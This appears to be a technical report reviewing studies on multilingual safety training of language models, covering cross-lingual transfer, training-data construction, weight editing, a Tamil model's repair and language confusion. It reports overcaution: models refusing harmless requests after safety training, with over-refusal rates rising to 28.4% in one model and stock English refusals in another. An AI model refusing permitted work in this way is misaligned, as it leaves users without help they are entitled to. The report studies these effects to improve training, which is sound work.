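Their results for individual languages suggest that some languages need their own training examples more than others. The set of six high-resource languages contains no Polish, but the 70B model trained on it gave unsafe answers to only 0.10% of Polish requests, slightly fewer than after balanced training. It evidently didn't need Polish examples. For Slovenian, the rate was still 11.14% after training on the six languages, and fell to 4.17% and 1.47% with the two sets that included Slovenian. Those sets were also the largest, but the contrast with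 Polish suggests that the Slovenian examples contributed to the drop.

The 70B model may also have received fewer weight updates from the same data. The published settings list twice as many processors for it as for the 8B model. If each processor worked on its own examples, as is usual, English-only training updated the 70B model's weights about 180 times, compared with about 360 times for the 8B model. That was enough to reduce the 70B model's unsafe-response rate in English to 0.05%, but nobody knows whether more updates would have helped in Slovenian.

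Dataset size can't explain the 8B results, because there the largest set did worst in the lower-resource languages.

### Transfer in each direction

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately. Every set had the same number of pairs, so these runs compare languages more fairly than the four mixtures do. They tested each of the 12 resulting models in all 12 languages.

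Raw rates are hard to compare across languages, because the untrained model started at 26% in German and 79% in Polish. A measure of relative transfer gets around this. It divides the fall in a language's unsafe-response rate after training on another language by the fall after training on that language itself:

$$
\text{relative transfer} = \frac{u_{\text{before}} - u_{\text{after training on another language}}}{u_{\text{before}} - u_{\text{after training on the same language}}}
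$$

The unsafe-response rate, *u*, started at 53.89% in Latvian and 74.71% in English. Training on English lowered the Latvian rate by 47.73 percentage points, to 6.16%, and training on Latvian lowered it by 45.82 points, to 8.07%. The reduction from English data was therefore 104% of the reduction from Latvian data. Training on Latvian lowered the English rate by 39.71 points, only 54% of the 73.77-point reduction from training on English.

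The two middle columns of the next table apply this formula to each language. They are this report's own calculations from the published rates; Krasnodębska and colleagues do not use the measure. The last column gives the share of the 8B model's replies that were in the user's language.

| Language | Its gain from English data | English's gain from its data | Replies in the language, before and after English-only training |
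|---|---|---|---|
| German | 98% | 96% | 88.1% → 44.6% |
| Italian | 103% | 96% | 98.6% → 84.1% |
| French | 94% | 100% | 97.9% → 95.1% |
| Spanish | 100% | 92% | 99.9% → 99.9% |
| Portuguese | 107% | 94% | 100% → 99.5% |
| Polish | 102% | 85% | 91.1% → 75.9% |
| Czech | 98% | 87% | 82.1% → 40.8% |
| Slovak | 102% | 77% | 73.8% → 23.4% |
| Slovenian | 99% | 77% | 87.1% → 43.7% |
| Lithuanian | 104% | 65% | 90.0% → 57.7% |
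| Latvian | 104% | 54% | 82.4% → 53.2% |

English data helped every language about as much as that language's own data did. Transfer from other languages to English was weaker, especially from the languages with the least text. A team that can train a model like this one on only one language should therefore choose English over Latvian, even if most of its users write in Latvian.

A weakness of this measure is that when both falls are large, the ratio is close to 100% even if the remaining rates differ a lot. French got 94% of its possible gain from English data, but its unsafe-response rate was 4.29% after English training, almost four times the 1.14% after French training.

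The model may understand Latvian too poorly to learn a general lesson from it. This is a more likely explanation for the asymmetry than poor training data, though the data might explain part of it. A researcher who read machine translations of 100 pairs per language judged 93 of the "worse" answers dangerous in English, but only 63 in Latvian. If many of these answers are harmless, DPO has less contrast to learn from. However, the French sample also had 63, and French data worked almost as well as English data in most languages. Ivanova found a similar asymmetry without any training, since the refusal directions that worked broadly came from languages in which the model already refused fairly reliably.

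Krasnodębska and colleagues also report that transfer works better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese. Transfer worked well in those pairs, but training on English worked better. Czech had an unsafe-response rate of 2.41% after training on English, 4.61% after training on Slovak and 5.60% after training on Polish. Lithuanian had a rate of 3.41% after training on English and 18.04% after training on Latvian, its closest relative in the set. These results give a team little reason to choose a related language over English.

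### Safe answers in the wrong language

After English-only training, the 8B model often stopped answering in the user's language (last column of the table), which is a reason to doubt the excellent transfer from English. The share of replies in the right language fell from 84.4% to less than half on average across the lower-resource languages, and to under a quarter in Slovak. The 70B model still answered in the user's language almost every time.

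Some of the safety that seems to transfer into Slovak probably comes from the 8B model replying in another language, in which it may refuse more reliably. After training on French alone, only 7.6% of the replies to Slovak requests were in Slovak, and 1.87% were unsafe. After training on Italian alone, 78.6% were in Slovak and 25.32% were unsafe. Training on Portuguese alone gave almost the same result as Italian. The pattern is less clear in Latvian and doesn't hold in Slovenian, so language switching can't be the whole explanation.

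Krasnodębska and colleagues also noticed the connection, and warn that forcing a small model to answer in the user's language can make it less safe. GPT-OSS-20B was an extreme case among the other models they tested. It gave unsafe answers to at most 2% of requests in each of the 12 languages, but it answered most non-English requests with the same stock refusal in English.

Training on non-English data did not stop the 8B model from answering in the wrong language. After training on all 12 languages, it answered 70.3% of lower-resource requests in the right language, more than after English-only training, but only 22.3% of French requests. After training on German alone, it answered only 17.0% of German requests in German. The small model seems to have been easily disrupted by this kind of training, whatever the language.

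A refusal in English may be good enough when a Slovak speaker asks for something dangerous, but it would be much worse if ordinary answers changed language too. Krasnodębska and colleagues used a model to grade replies to 50 harmless tasks per language on a scale from 1 to 5. In the lower-resource languages, the 8B model's average correctness score fell from 2.05 to 1.14 after English-only training and to 1.71 after balanced training. Several columns of scores are identical in the fluency and correctness tables, which suggests copying errors, so these numbers are only a rough guide. On Global MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, no training set changed the average by more than about a third of a point, but the test is multiple-choice, so it would not show whether a model writes in the wrong language.

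The study does not measure over-refusal, although every training pair teaches the model to refuse and none contains a harmless request it should answer. The results therefore do not show which set of training languages leads to the most over-refusal.

### English-only training in other models

Two other models of about the same size as the smaller Llama responded very differently to English-only safety data. Miao and colleagues trained only the small share of weights they link to refusal, and compared English examples with and without added translations. In Gemma 2 9B, English examples alone cut the average unsafe-response rate on MultiJail to 3.87%, and this drop was about five-sixths as large as the one with translations.

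Training Qwen3-8B on English alone did not make it safer on MultiJail. Its rate of unsafe responses after training was 23.39%. The table gives a starting rate of 15.17%, but that figure appears to have been swapped with the 22.79% listed for the other test. The rate did not fall from either starting point. With the translations added, it was 8.29%. A rule that small models need only English would have failed here, so a team has to test its own model.

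Adding languages can also make a model safer in languages missing from the training data. Miao and colleagues trained Gemma with one language left out at a time and tested it in that language. Across five languages, the average rate on MultiJail fell from 10.10% to 3.87%. The drop was larger in Korean (10.16% to 1.90%) than in Bengali (13.02% to 7.30%).

*How I Aligned Your Model* describes a larger test, in which models received safety training in 44 languages and were tested on 16 held-out languages. In the held-out languages, the unsafe-response rate fell from 11.0% to 2.3% in Apertus-8B, from 15.1% to 3.3% in Olmo-3-7B and from 16.0% to 2.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. After training, these rates were at most 1.2 points above those in the trained languages. Some languages improved less than the average, such as Hausa, where Apertus's rate fell only from 11.1% to 6.9%. Refusals of harmless requests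 outside English also rose, from 2.7% to 19.8% in Olmo and from 4.5% to 5.3% in Llama. The experiment had no English-only run for comparison, so it shows that training on many languages transfers well, but not that it transfers better than training on English alone.

The same researchers retested a public RefusEU model on MultiJail. It gave no unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, while the original Llama gave unsafe answers an average of 4.3% of the time in those languages. This may mean that training on European languages carries over to very different ones, though a model that refused everything would get the same score.

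Training against toxic or stereotyped text raises the same question about English data, and there is better evidence on side effects. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) evaluated seven models in 20 languages. They dropped three that too often continued a text in the wrong language, then fine-tuned the other four and their base versions on English data.

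The training method mattered as much as the training language. DPO on 25,000 English pairs reduced toxicity in English and the other languages, which agrees with Li and colleagues' detoxification result. Ordinary fine-tuning on the non-toxic answers from the same pairs made the models more toxic. For stereotypes, ordinary fine-tuning on 95,000 English sentences worked better than DPO, although the DPO set had only 1,100 pairs. If an English fix fails in Dutch, the first thing to check is whether it worked in English.

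Neplenbroek and colleagues measured toxicity only in continuations written in the language of the prompt, so the reductions they found can't come from a model switching to English. That makes their results better evidence of transfer than the 8B results on RefusEU. But whenever a fix transferred, at least one measure of writing in the other languages got worse. After detoxification, Llama 3.1 continued in the wrong language more often, while the two Aya models kept to the right language but wrote less fluently. The fine-tuning that reduced stereotypes also lowered scores on knowledge questions and made the text more repetitive.

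Neplenbroek and colleagues found that, in all the models except the Aya ones, detoxification transferred better to languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.6 in strength. Similarity to English in language family, geography or grammar did not reliably predict transfer. Cohere deliberately trained the Aya models on 23 languages, which may be why a language's share of the web mattered less for them. The researchers recommend fine-tuning in the user's language instead of relying on English, above all for lower-resource languages. Their results justify the warning about side effects, but the researchers did not train in other languages, so the results can't show that such training would avoid those effects. The 8B model that stopped answering in German after German-only training suggests that it might not.

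### Harms that depend on local knowledge

RefusEU covers the same categories of crime and abuse in every language. Other harms differ from place to place, and English data may not cover them. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes global harms from local ones. People almost anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as encouraging suicide, while recognising a local harm takes some knowledge of a culture or its history. One of the paper's examples of a local harm is prejudice against the Badjao, an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out.

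Paid native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful prompts and labeled each one. About a third of the prompts involved local harms, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The researchers then fine-tuned Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, in six of the languages. The safety examples in the training data covered only global harms, only local harms, or both. The table shows how much harmful answers fell compared with the model before fine-tuning.

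| Safety examples | Global harms, fine-tuning | Local harms, fine-tuning | Global harms, DPO added | Local harms, DPO added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 64.8% | 56.7% | 66.2% | 59.3% |
| Local only | 69.5% | 58.6% | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Both | 65.1% | 60.1% | 64.3% | 59.7% |

Training on global harms alone removed well over half of the harmful answers to local prompts, so local data is not essential for a first large improvement. With DPO, training on local examples reduced both local and global harms more than training on global examples did. Aakanksha and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of harm share something a model can learn.

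The row for both kinds is a reason for caution. With DPO, adding local examples to global ones made almost no difference, though it should have helped if local examples were so much more useful. Without DPO, the three sets were within about 5 points of each other. The advantage of local-only data might come from the particular examples or from chance, and the result would need repeating before a team paid for a dataset based on it.

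The grading is another weak point. In a sample of answers from the model trained with DPO, GPT-4 judged 14.4% harmful and native speakers 30.5%. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be worse at recognising local harms. If so, the figures for those harms are the least reliable in the table. In French, harmful answers fell by 32.1% overall, but harmful answers to local prompts became more common.

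Every run used the same six languages, so the study can't show whether examples of local harms in Hindi protect Arabic speakers from local harms of their own, which is the most important question for transfer. *How I Aligned Your Model* comes closer to answering this because it also tested the trained models on culturally adapted prompts in 15 held-out languages. The unsafe-response rate on these prompts fell from 13.7% to 0.1% in Apertus and from 10.5% to 1.3% in Llama, without any local examples from those languages.

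However, these prompts were only partly local. Each one kept the structure of an English request, so a model could recognise the harm without knowing anything about the local group the prompt named. A model would need local knowledge to recognise a remark that is offensive only because of what happened in one region. There is still no good evidence that data from one culture protects people in another from harms of that kind, so examples from native speakers are the safer choice.

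### A rule for choosing

The rule below assumes that the team has confirmed the failure and verified that the fix works in the language of the training data.

| Situation | What to train on | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| Model of about 70B, global harms, users in lower-resource languages | Examples in each of those languages as well as English | Moderate to weak: large differences, but one model and unequal amounts of data |
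| Model of about 8B, global harms | English first, then other languages if unsafe or wrong-language answers remain | Mixed: English-only training worked in Llama and Gemma and failed on one test in Qwen |
| Budget for only one language | English, even if most users write in a lower-resource language | Moderate for European languages in one 8B model; untested in languages such as Yoruba |
| Users in languages for which no data exists | As many other languages as possible | Moderate: two studies with held-out languages, all in models of 7B to 9B |
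| Toxic text | English pairs with DPO, then a check of fluency in each language | Fairly strong for transfer: two independent studies and several model families |
| Harms that depend on local history or culture | Global examples, plus examples by native speakers in each language | Weak: no study has tested deeply local harms across languages |

The division by model size is the least certain part of the rule. It rests on two versions of Llama that other developers had modified before the experiment, and Qwen3-8B does not fit it. A team with a 70B model could test it cheaply by training one copy on English pairs and another on the same number of pairs spread over its users' languages. If both copies performed equally well in the weakest language, the money for translation would be better spent on more English examples.

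## Making training data from the failures found

A diagnosed failure usually consists of one request and one bad answer. Once a team has chosen its training languages, it needs many requests of the same kind to fix the failure, with a good answer to each and, for preference tuning, a worse answer too. The failed request belongs in the test set, because a model trained on it might learn to handle only that request.

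### Translated answers

The simplest source of examples is English data that already works. A team translates the requests and answers with a program, asks native speakers to check a sample, and fine-tunes the model on the result. Any translation errors appear in the answers as well as the requests, and the model learns to imitate the program's phrasing.

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of several kinds of training data and how well their effects carried over to other languages. They trained models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them on MultiJail in those languages and six held-out ones: Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. One dataset used the model's own English answers, translated by GPT-4o. For another, GPT-4o wrote new safe answers in each language, and for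 DPO it also wrote a harmful answer to each request.

The table gives average results for Llama 3 8B. A reply counts as a failure if it is harmful or makes no sense, but very few of this model's replies made no sense.

| Training data | Cost of answers | Failures, trained languages | Failures, held-out languages | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.7% | 28.9% | 48.2% |
| English answers, translated | $450 | 7.5% | 16.0% | 34.3% |
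| Safe answers written in each language | $650 | 4.0% | 11.5% | 17.7% |
| Safe and harmful answers, with DPO | $1,200 | 3.3% | 11.9% | 41.5% |
| No answers (self-distillation) | $0 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 48.2% |

Translated answers gave the weakest protection. Safe answers written in each language worked better, but fine-tuning Llama on them lowered its score on the multiple-choice knowledge test to below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because it often failed to answer in the expected form. Qwen3-8B lost only about 5 points after the same kind of training. DPO did less damage to Llama. Most of Llama's remaining failures in held-out languages were in Swahili, where the failure rate was still 53.3%.

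### Self-distillation

Self-distillation trains one copy of the model to match another, so it needs no ready-made answers. The teacher copy receives a request in, say, Bengali, the same request in English, and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The student copy receives only the Bengali request and writes an answer. At each token of that answer, the training program compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to the possible next tokens. It then adjusts the student's weights, but not the teacher's, to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

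Some tokens matter more than others in deciding whether an answer is a refusal, so Qin and colleagues give each one a weight:

$$
w_t = \left(1 - \frac{H_t}{\log K}\right)\left(1 - p_S(y_t^*)\right)
$$

*H<sub>t</sub>* measures how evenly the teacher spreads probability over its *K* most likely next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and log *K* when all of them are equally likely. The teacher's most likely token is *y<sub>t</sub>*\*, and *p<sub>S</sub>* is the probability the student gives it. The weight is highest where the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one token and the student gives that token little. If the first bracket is 0.9 and the student gives the token a 20% chance, the weight is 0.72. If the first bracket is 0.5 and the student gives it a 90% chance, the weight is 0.05. Without these weights, Llama 3's failure rate across all ten languages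 was 3.3% instead of 2.0%.

The $0 in the table covers only the answers. A team still needs accurate translations of the requests and computing time to run the teacher. The training requests in this study came from XSafety, whose developers used machine translation followed by two rounds of professional proofreading.

The method also depends on the model already refusing reliably in English. A team can check this before training by giving the unmodified model the teacher's extra information. Without any training, this information cut the average failure rate from 21.2% to 3.8% in Llama 3 and from 21.7% to 5.7% in Qwen3-8B. For a model that is least safe in English, as many Grok configurations were, another language might make a better source. Qwen3's failure rate after training was 11.8% with Chinese as the source and 10.0% with English.

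Self-distillation doesn't teach the model a language it can't write. Qwen3's failure rate in Swahili fell only from 94.9% to 67.6%. Harmful replies accounted for 6.7 points of the remaining failures, and nonsense for the other 61. In one case the model's English reasoning correctly identified a request as harmful, but its Swahili answer was incoherent.

### Choosing a reliable English answer

A model's English answer can be wrong, and training other languages to match it would spread the error. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CM-Align*, reduce this risk by looking for agreement among many English answers. For a maths question, the method works like this:

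1. The model answers the question 30 times in English. The most common result wins, and one answer with that result becomes the reference.
2. The model answers a translation of the question 30 times in each of the other languages.
3. In each language, an answer that agrees with the reference becomes the better half of a DPO pair, and one that disagrees becomes the worse half.
4. The team drops questions on which all the answers agree, because they provide no contrast.

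For programming and open-ended tasks, a measure of similarity between answers replaces the vote.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 4,500 maths questions in five languages and tested it in those and five held-out ones. In a version that also used the known correct answers, average accuracy rose from 64.3% to 72.3% in the trained languages and from 53.3% to 59.4% in the held-out ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on translated solutions gave 69.4% and 55.8%, and fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions gave a similar 67.8% and 56.7%, so most of the advantage probably comes from training on pairs.

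The main tests covered maths, programming and general instructions, so it is unclear how well the method would repair refusals. Agreement between attempts could be a poor guide to the safe response, because if a model complies with a harmful English request in 20 of 30 attempts, the vote would make compliance the reference. A team using this method for safety should have a person or a validated judge check that each English reference is safe.

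### Templates with local names

The models that translate best have often had safety training, so they may refuse to translate harmful requests. Translations also keep the names and institutions from the English original. MSafeTemp, the dataset for the 44-language experiment in *How I Aligned Your Model*, uses templates to avoid both problems.

The process starts with 2,500 harmful English requests. A language model finds the words that make each request harmful and replaces them with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal drug. This leaves a template that is harmless enough to translate. The model translates it into each language and writes two paraphrases, and a second model checks the results. The first model then fills the blanks in three ways. Harmful terms in the target language recreate the original request. Names from a list of local groups, events and institutions, which another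 model has checked, produce a localised version. Harmless terms produce a similar request that a model should answer, so a question about obtaining an illegal drug might become one about an ordinary medicine.

Each template can yield many variants, which risks leaks between training and testing. The developers therefore kept every variant of 500 of the English requests out of training. The dataset's test prompts cover 60 languages.

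Local names seem to change which requests fail more than they make requests harder. With the wording held fixed, fewer than half of the requests that failed in at least one version, localised or generic, failed in both. A team that trains only on translations would probably miss some of these failures.

After fine-tuning and DPO, the unsafe-response rate in the trained languages other than English fell from 10.2% to 1.1% in Apertus-8B, from 24.3% to 2.8% in Olmo-3-7B and from 16.0% to 2.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. The held-out languages ended at nearly the same rates. In Amharic, one of the training languages, Olmo's rate instead rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Perhaps its Amharic answers before training were often too incoherent to be harmful.

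The models also got worse at general tasks. Accuracy on a set of English maths problems fell from 63.3% to 51.4% in Apertus, from 83.0% to 76.2% in Olmo and from 84.0% to 68.5% in Llama. On a test of general knowledge, Apertus stayed level, while Olmo lost about 5 points and Llama about 8. The developers suspect that the general instructions they mixed in with the safety examples were not good enough.

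### Editing a few weights

Editing the weights directly avoids training altogether. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, first find neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. They record how these neurons respond to harmful requests in English, then calculate a change to the neurons' weights, Δ*W*, that should produce similar responses in another language:

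$$
\min_{\Delta W} \; \lVert X_{\text{harmful}}\,\Delta W - D \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert X_{\text{harmless}}\,\Delta W \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta W \rVert^2
$$

*X*<sub>harmful</sub> holds the internal states that harmful requests in the other language produce, and *D* is the gap between the neurons' current responses and the English ones. The first term is small when the edit closes this gap. The second is small when the edit hardly changes how the neurons respond to harmless requests, and the third keeps the edit itself small. The constants γ and λ weight the last two terms. A further limit on the complexity of Δ*W* makes the edit less likely to fit quirks of the few examples. A single calculation gives the best edit.

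Liang and colleagues tested each language with 313 harmful requests.

| Language | Llama 3.2 3B, unsafe answers before and after | Qwen2.5 7B, unsafe answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6 → 4 | 16 → 3 |
| Chinese | 9 → 3 | 12 → 5 |
| Vietnamese | 10 → 2 | 21 → 6 |
| Japanese | 79 → 34 | 39 → 9 |
| Bengali | 110 → 65 | 98 → 60 |
| Hebrew | 39 → 46 | 48 → 24 |

The edit helped in every language except Hebrew, where Llama became slightly less safe. Scores for maths and general knowledge changed by less than half a point in both models. Safety in Bengali improved but remained the lowest of any language, so the edit alone would not be enough there. Combining the edit with a form of preference tuning cut Qwen's unsafe answers in Bengali to 11, compared with 25 for the tuning alone.

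Liang and colleagues call their test "zero-shot" because none of the test requests went into the calculation. But the method uses other requests in the languages it repairs, so these results don't show transfer to a held-out language.

### Comparing the routes

The studies used different models, tests and judges, so the table below compares the strength of their evidence and not their unsafe-response rates.

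| Route | What the team must supply | Work for native speakers | Evidence of transfer to held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated answers | English requests and answers, and a translation program | Check requests and answers | Moderate: failures in six languages fell by just under half in Llama 3 |
| Self-distillation | Translated requests and a model that refuses reliably in English | Check requests | Strong in Llama 3; weaker in Qwen3, which writes poor Swahili |
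| Agreement with English answers | Translated questions and computing time for 30 answers to each | Check questions | Moderate for maths; unknown for refusals |
| Templates | Harmful English requests, a strong multilingual model and model judges | Check the filled templates, especially the harmless ones | Strong: 16 languages and three models |
| Weight editing | A small set of translated requests and access to the weights | Check requests | Unknown |

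Self-distillation is a good first choice for a model that refuses well in English and writes the target language competently. Templates take more work, but they provide harmless twins of harmful requests and local names. All of these methods still need someone who can read the language, because a mistranslated request undermines them.

### A repair cycle in Tamil

These experiments start with ready-made collections of harmful requests, whereas a developer repairing its own model starts with the failures it has noticed. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, describe such a repair of their model Agaram in detail, including the parts that failed. Agaram has 2.5 billion weights and replies in Tamil script, English and Tanglish, which is Tamil typed in Latin letters and often mixed with English words. They spent about $13,900 in computing credits and paid services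 on Agaram and a smaller predecessor.

After initial fine-tuning on 134,428 conversations, the developers read the model's replies and found four kinds of failure that its average scores had not revealed:

- It gave false information about itself, for example by agreeing with a user that it was a version of Llama.
- It gave tips for cheating in an exam, and no helpline number to a user describing thoughts of self-harm.
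- It paraphrased irrelevant search results as if they answered the question.
- It stated false facts fluently.

The developers then ran three short rounds of fine-tuning aimed at these failures. For each failure they wrote scenarios, such as a message from someone in distress who asks the assistant to keep it secret. A larger open model, Gemma-4-31B, generated the conversations, and a program rejected any that broke a rule, for example by leaving the helpline number out of the opening sentences of a reply to a person in crisis. Between 61% and 73% of the examples in each round came from earlier training, a practice called replay that helps a model keep its existing abilities.

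The repairs seemed to work on the developers' own tests, though the developers had written the training scenarios in response to failures on these same tests. The helpline number appeared in none of ten crisis replies after the first round and in seven after the last. Fully correct replies about the model's identity rose from 6 to 8 out of 15.

The results were different on a set of 50 everyday prompts that had not influenced the training. The model gave an average of 21.0 usable replies before the three rounds and 22.3 after, while a control copy trained only on replay gave 22.0. Fifty prompts are too few to reveal a small improvement, but the control's similar score suggests that the new examples did little for ordinary conversation.

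Three of the original failures also persisted through all three rounds. The model still accepted a user's claim that it had 70 billion weights, and it sometimes denied that its developer had created it. It still answered a casual request for help switching off the security logs on an office laptop, even though the training data included 47 refusals written for that scenario.

A four-day public trial then revealed a problem that wasn't on the developers' list. About two thirds of the model's replies in the first two days were failures. Of these, 205 were incoherent or off-topic and 45 were factually wrong. Most visitors wanted to chat, and the model answered "hi" with a repeating list of its own topics.

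Kumaresan and colleagues wrote new examples based on these failures. Each one kept the model's bad reply, added an objection from the user and ended with a correction. The model trained only on the correction. Other examples showed the model defending a right answer, to keep it from giving in to every objection. Training on this data did not clearly work better than replay alone. A revised round fixed some failures and introduced others.

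The developers stopped adding rounds and fine-tuned the original base model again. The first retrained version was better at conversation but worse at translation, which made up only 1.4% of the text the model learned to write. For the final version, they raised that share to about a fifth and changed several other things, and translation recovered. On 100 new prompts, a model judge preferred the final version 52 times and the version from the public trial 23 times. But the final version still helped with the request about security logs and with cheating in an exam, although its training data included refusals for both.

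### Why a known failure can survive

The Agaram study does not establish why the 47 refusals failed. One possible cause is a rounding fault. In a later repair round, the developers found that their program had rounded most weight changes to zero, so only about 1% of the weights had changed. The three targeted rounds stored weights in the same way and may have had the same fault. But the failure persisted after the developers found the fault and retrained the model, so rounding is unlikely to be the only cause.

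The number and variety of examples may matter more. The MSafeTemp training data contains about 208,000 refusals, with many wordings of each kind of request. A model that has seen 47 refusals for one scenario might learn to refuse requests worded like those examples, but not the same request in a more casual tone. Agaram may also have been unable to recognise the harm. Its scores on knowledge tests were close to chance, and it invented the menu steps it gave for switching off the logs. If a model can't tell that a request is harmful, more examples of polite refusals may not help.

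Writing many examples for a failure therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped failing. A team needs to test the model on new requests of the same kind, in different wordings and in every script its users type. The team should also train a control copy on replay alone, as Kumaresan and colleagues did. Otherwise it could credit the new examples with an improvement that any further training would have produced.

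Sometimes the best fix is outside the model. Kumaresan and colleagues advise anyone who builds an application on Agaram to display crisis helplines in the application itself, so the helplines appear whatever the model writes.

### Pairing refusals with harmless examples

Training on refusals can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. Suppose a team adds 1,000 refusals in Tanglish, while all its harmless examples are in English. A model could fit this data perfectly by refusing everything in Tanglish. If the team also adds 1,000 harmless Tanglish requests with helpful answers, that rule fails on half of the Tanglish examples, so the model has to respond based on what the user wants.

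Script matters for the same reason. In the first two days of Agaram's public trial, 45% of visitors' messages were in Tanglish and 13% in Tamil script. If the harmless examples were all in Tamil script, the model could learn to treat Tamil words in Latin letters as a sign of danger. This argument follows from how training works, but the studies in this section don't test it directly.

Agaram's search failure shows how a model can pick up such a shortcut. Every search in the training conversations returned relevant results. The model had never seen results it should ignore, so it treated an irrelevant page as the answer.

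Template twins make shortcuts harder to learn because they share the harmful request's language and almost all of its wording. In the first stage of training, *How I Aligned Your Model* gave refusals 10.5% of the total weight, answers to harmless requests 16% and general instructions the rest. In 53,184 of the 58,272 DPO pairs for Apertus, the preferred response was a helpful answer to a harmless request and the rejected response was a refusal.

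Even with this much harmless data, over-refusal rose at first. The table shows the share of harmless twins each model refused, averaged over the non-English languages.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

DPO undid most of the damage in Llama and left Apertus refusing less than at the start, but Olmo still refused about seven times as many harmless requests as before. The same recipe can suit one model and not another, so a team should measure over-refusal after each stage.

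Harmless data can also protect general ability. When Liang and colleagues left the harmless examples out of their calculation for Llama 3.2 1B, the unsafe-response rate hardly changed (17.3% compared with 17.5%), but accuracy in maths fell from 18.4% to 11.0%, which safety tests alone would not have shown.

The harmless twins need more human checking than the harmful requests. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers reviewed a sample of MSafeTemp in 11 languages. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful to them. If they are right, training a model to answer every twin would teach it to comply with some harmful requests. Some of the refusals in the table above may also have been correct. A team with only a few hours of a native speaker's time should probably use them to check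 the harmless twins.

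## Fixing wrong-language replies, missing facts and weak reasoning

Most of the repairs so far taught models to refuse harmful requests or avoid toxic text. Wrong-language replies, missing facts and weak reasoning are different faults, and training data in one language may do more to fix them in other languages than it did for those repairs, or less.

### Measuring wrong-language replies

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual test for language confusion, the Language Confusion Benchmark. It covers 15 languages. In 2,600 prompts, the user writes in one language and expects a reply in the same language. In another 4,500, the user asks in English for a reply in a different language.

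The main score is the line-level pass rate, the share of replies in which an automatic detector finds that every line is in the right language. Suppose a model writes four Arabic replies of five lines each, and one of the 20 lines is in English. Then 95% of the lines are in Arabic, but the pass rate is 75%, because one of the four replies contains an error. Among the replies that pass, a word-level pass rate measures the share with no stray foreign words.

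On same-language prompts, Llama 3 70B had a pass rate of 98.3% in Spanish, 31.0% in German and zero in Korean. Its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 99.0%, so developers can almost eliminate this failure. Requests in English for a reply in another language remained harder. Llama 3.1 averaged 81.4% on these and GPT-4o averaged 92.4%.

Marchisio and colleagues trace much of the problem to fine-tuning centred on English. The base version of Llama 3 70B had an average pass rate of 94.7% across six languages, while the version fine-tuned for chat had 12.1%. The rate for Command R, a multilingual model from Cohere, rose from 85.9% in the base version to 99.6% after fine-tuning.

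Slips into the wrong language are also partly due to chance, because a model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut Command R's word-level pass rate from 97.2% to 86.5% on average, and from 96.9% to 74.5% in Japanese. At nine points where the model slipped into English while writing Chinese, it was choosing among 3.6 tokens on average, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. This fits the temperature results, though nine cases are very few.

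### Example prompts and multilingual tuning

Marchisio and colleagues compared repairs, starting from the base version of Command R. They either put worked examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model, with preference tuning as a further step. The table gives line-level pass rates.

| Repair | Reply in the prompt's language | Reply in another language, requested in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 1.1% |
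| Five examples in the prompt | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| English fine-tuning | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| English fine-tuning and preference tuning | 74.3% | 85.7% |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 98.3% | 78.2% |
| Multilingual fine-tuning and preference tuning | 98.9% | 89.4% |

English-only fine-tuning made the model worse at replying in the language of the prompt. Multilingual fine-tuning avoided this even though 90% of its data was also in English. When the instruction was in English, English-only fine-tuning worked as well as multilingual fine-tuning, probably because the model mainly had to learn to follow phrases such as "reply in French".

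The examples in the prompt were in languages other than the one being tested, so the model could keep to Korean without a Korean example. Prompt examples work best with base models. Adding one to the prompt for the finished Command R cut its same-language pass rate from 98.6% to 68.3%. Preference tuning also lowered the word-level pass rate, from 98.7% in the base model to 93.4%, even with multilingual data.

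### Intervening where the switch occurs

Replies often switch to the wrong language at a single token. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, found the first wrong-language token in each confused reply from Llama 3 8B. They replaced it with the token that a multilingual version of the model would have chosen, then let the original model continue. The average line-level pass rate, the share of replies with every line in the right language, rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. In Korean it rose only from 23% to 45%.

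This experiment needs a second model that already works, so it is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it. Nie and colleagues also found that in the model's middle layers, the most likely next tokens were mostly English, whatever the language of the prompt. In the last few layers, tokens in the user's language became more likely than English ones in successful replies but not in confused ones.

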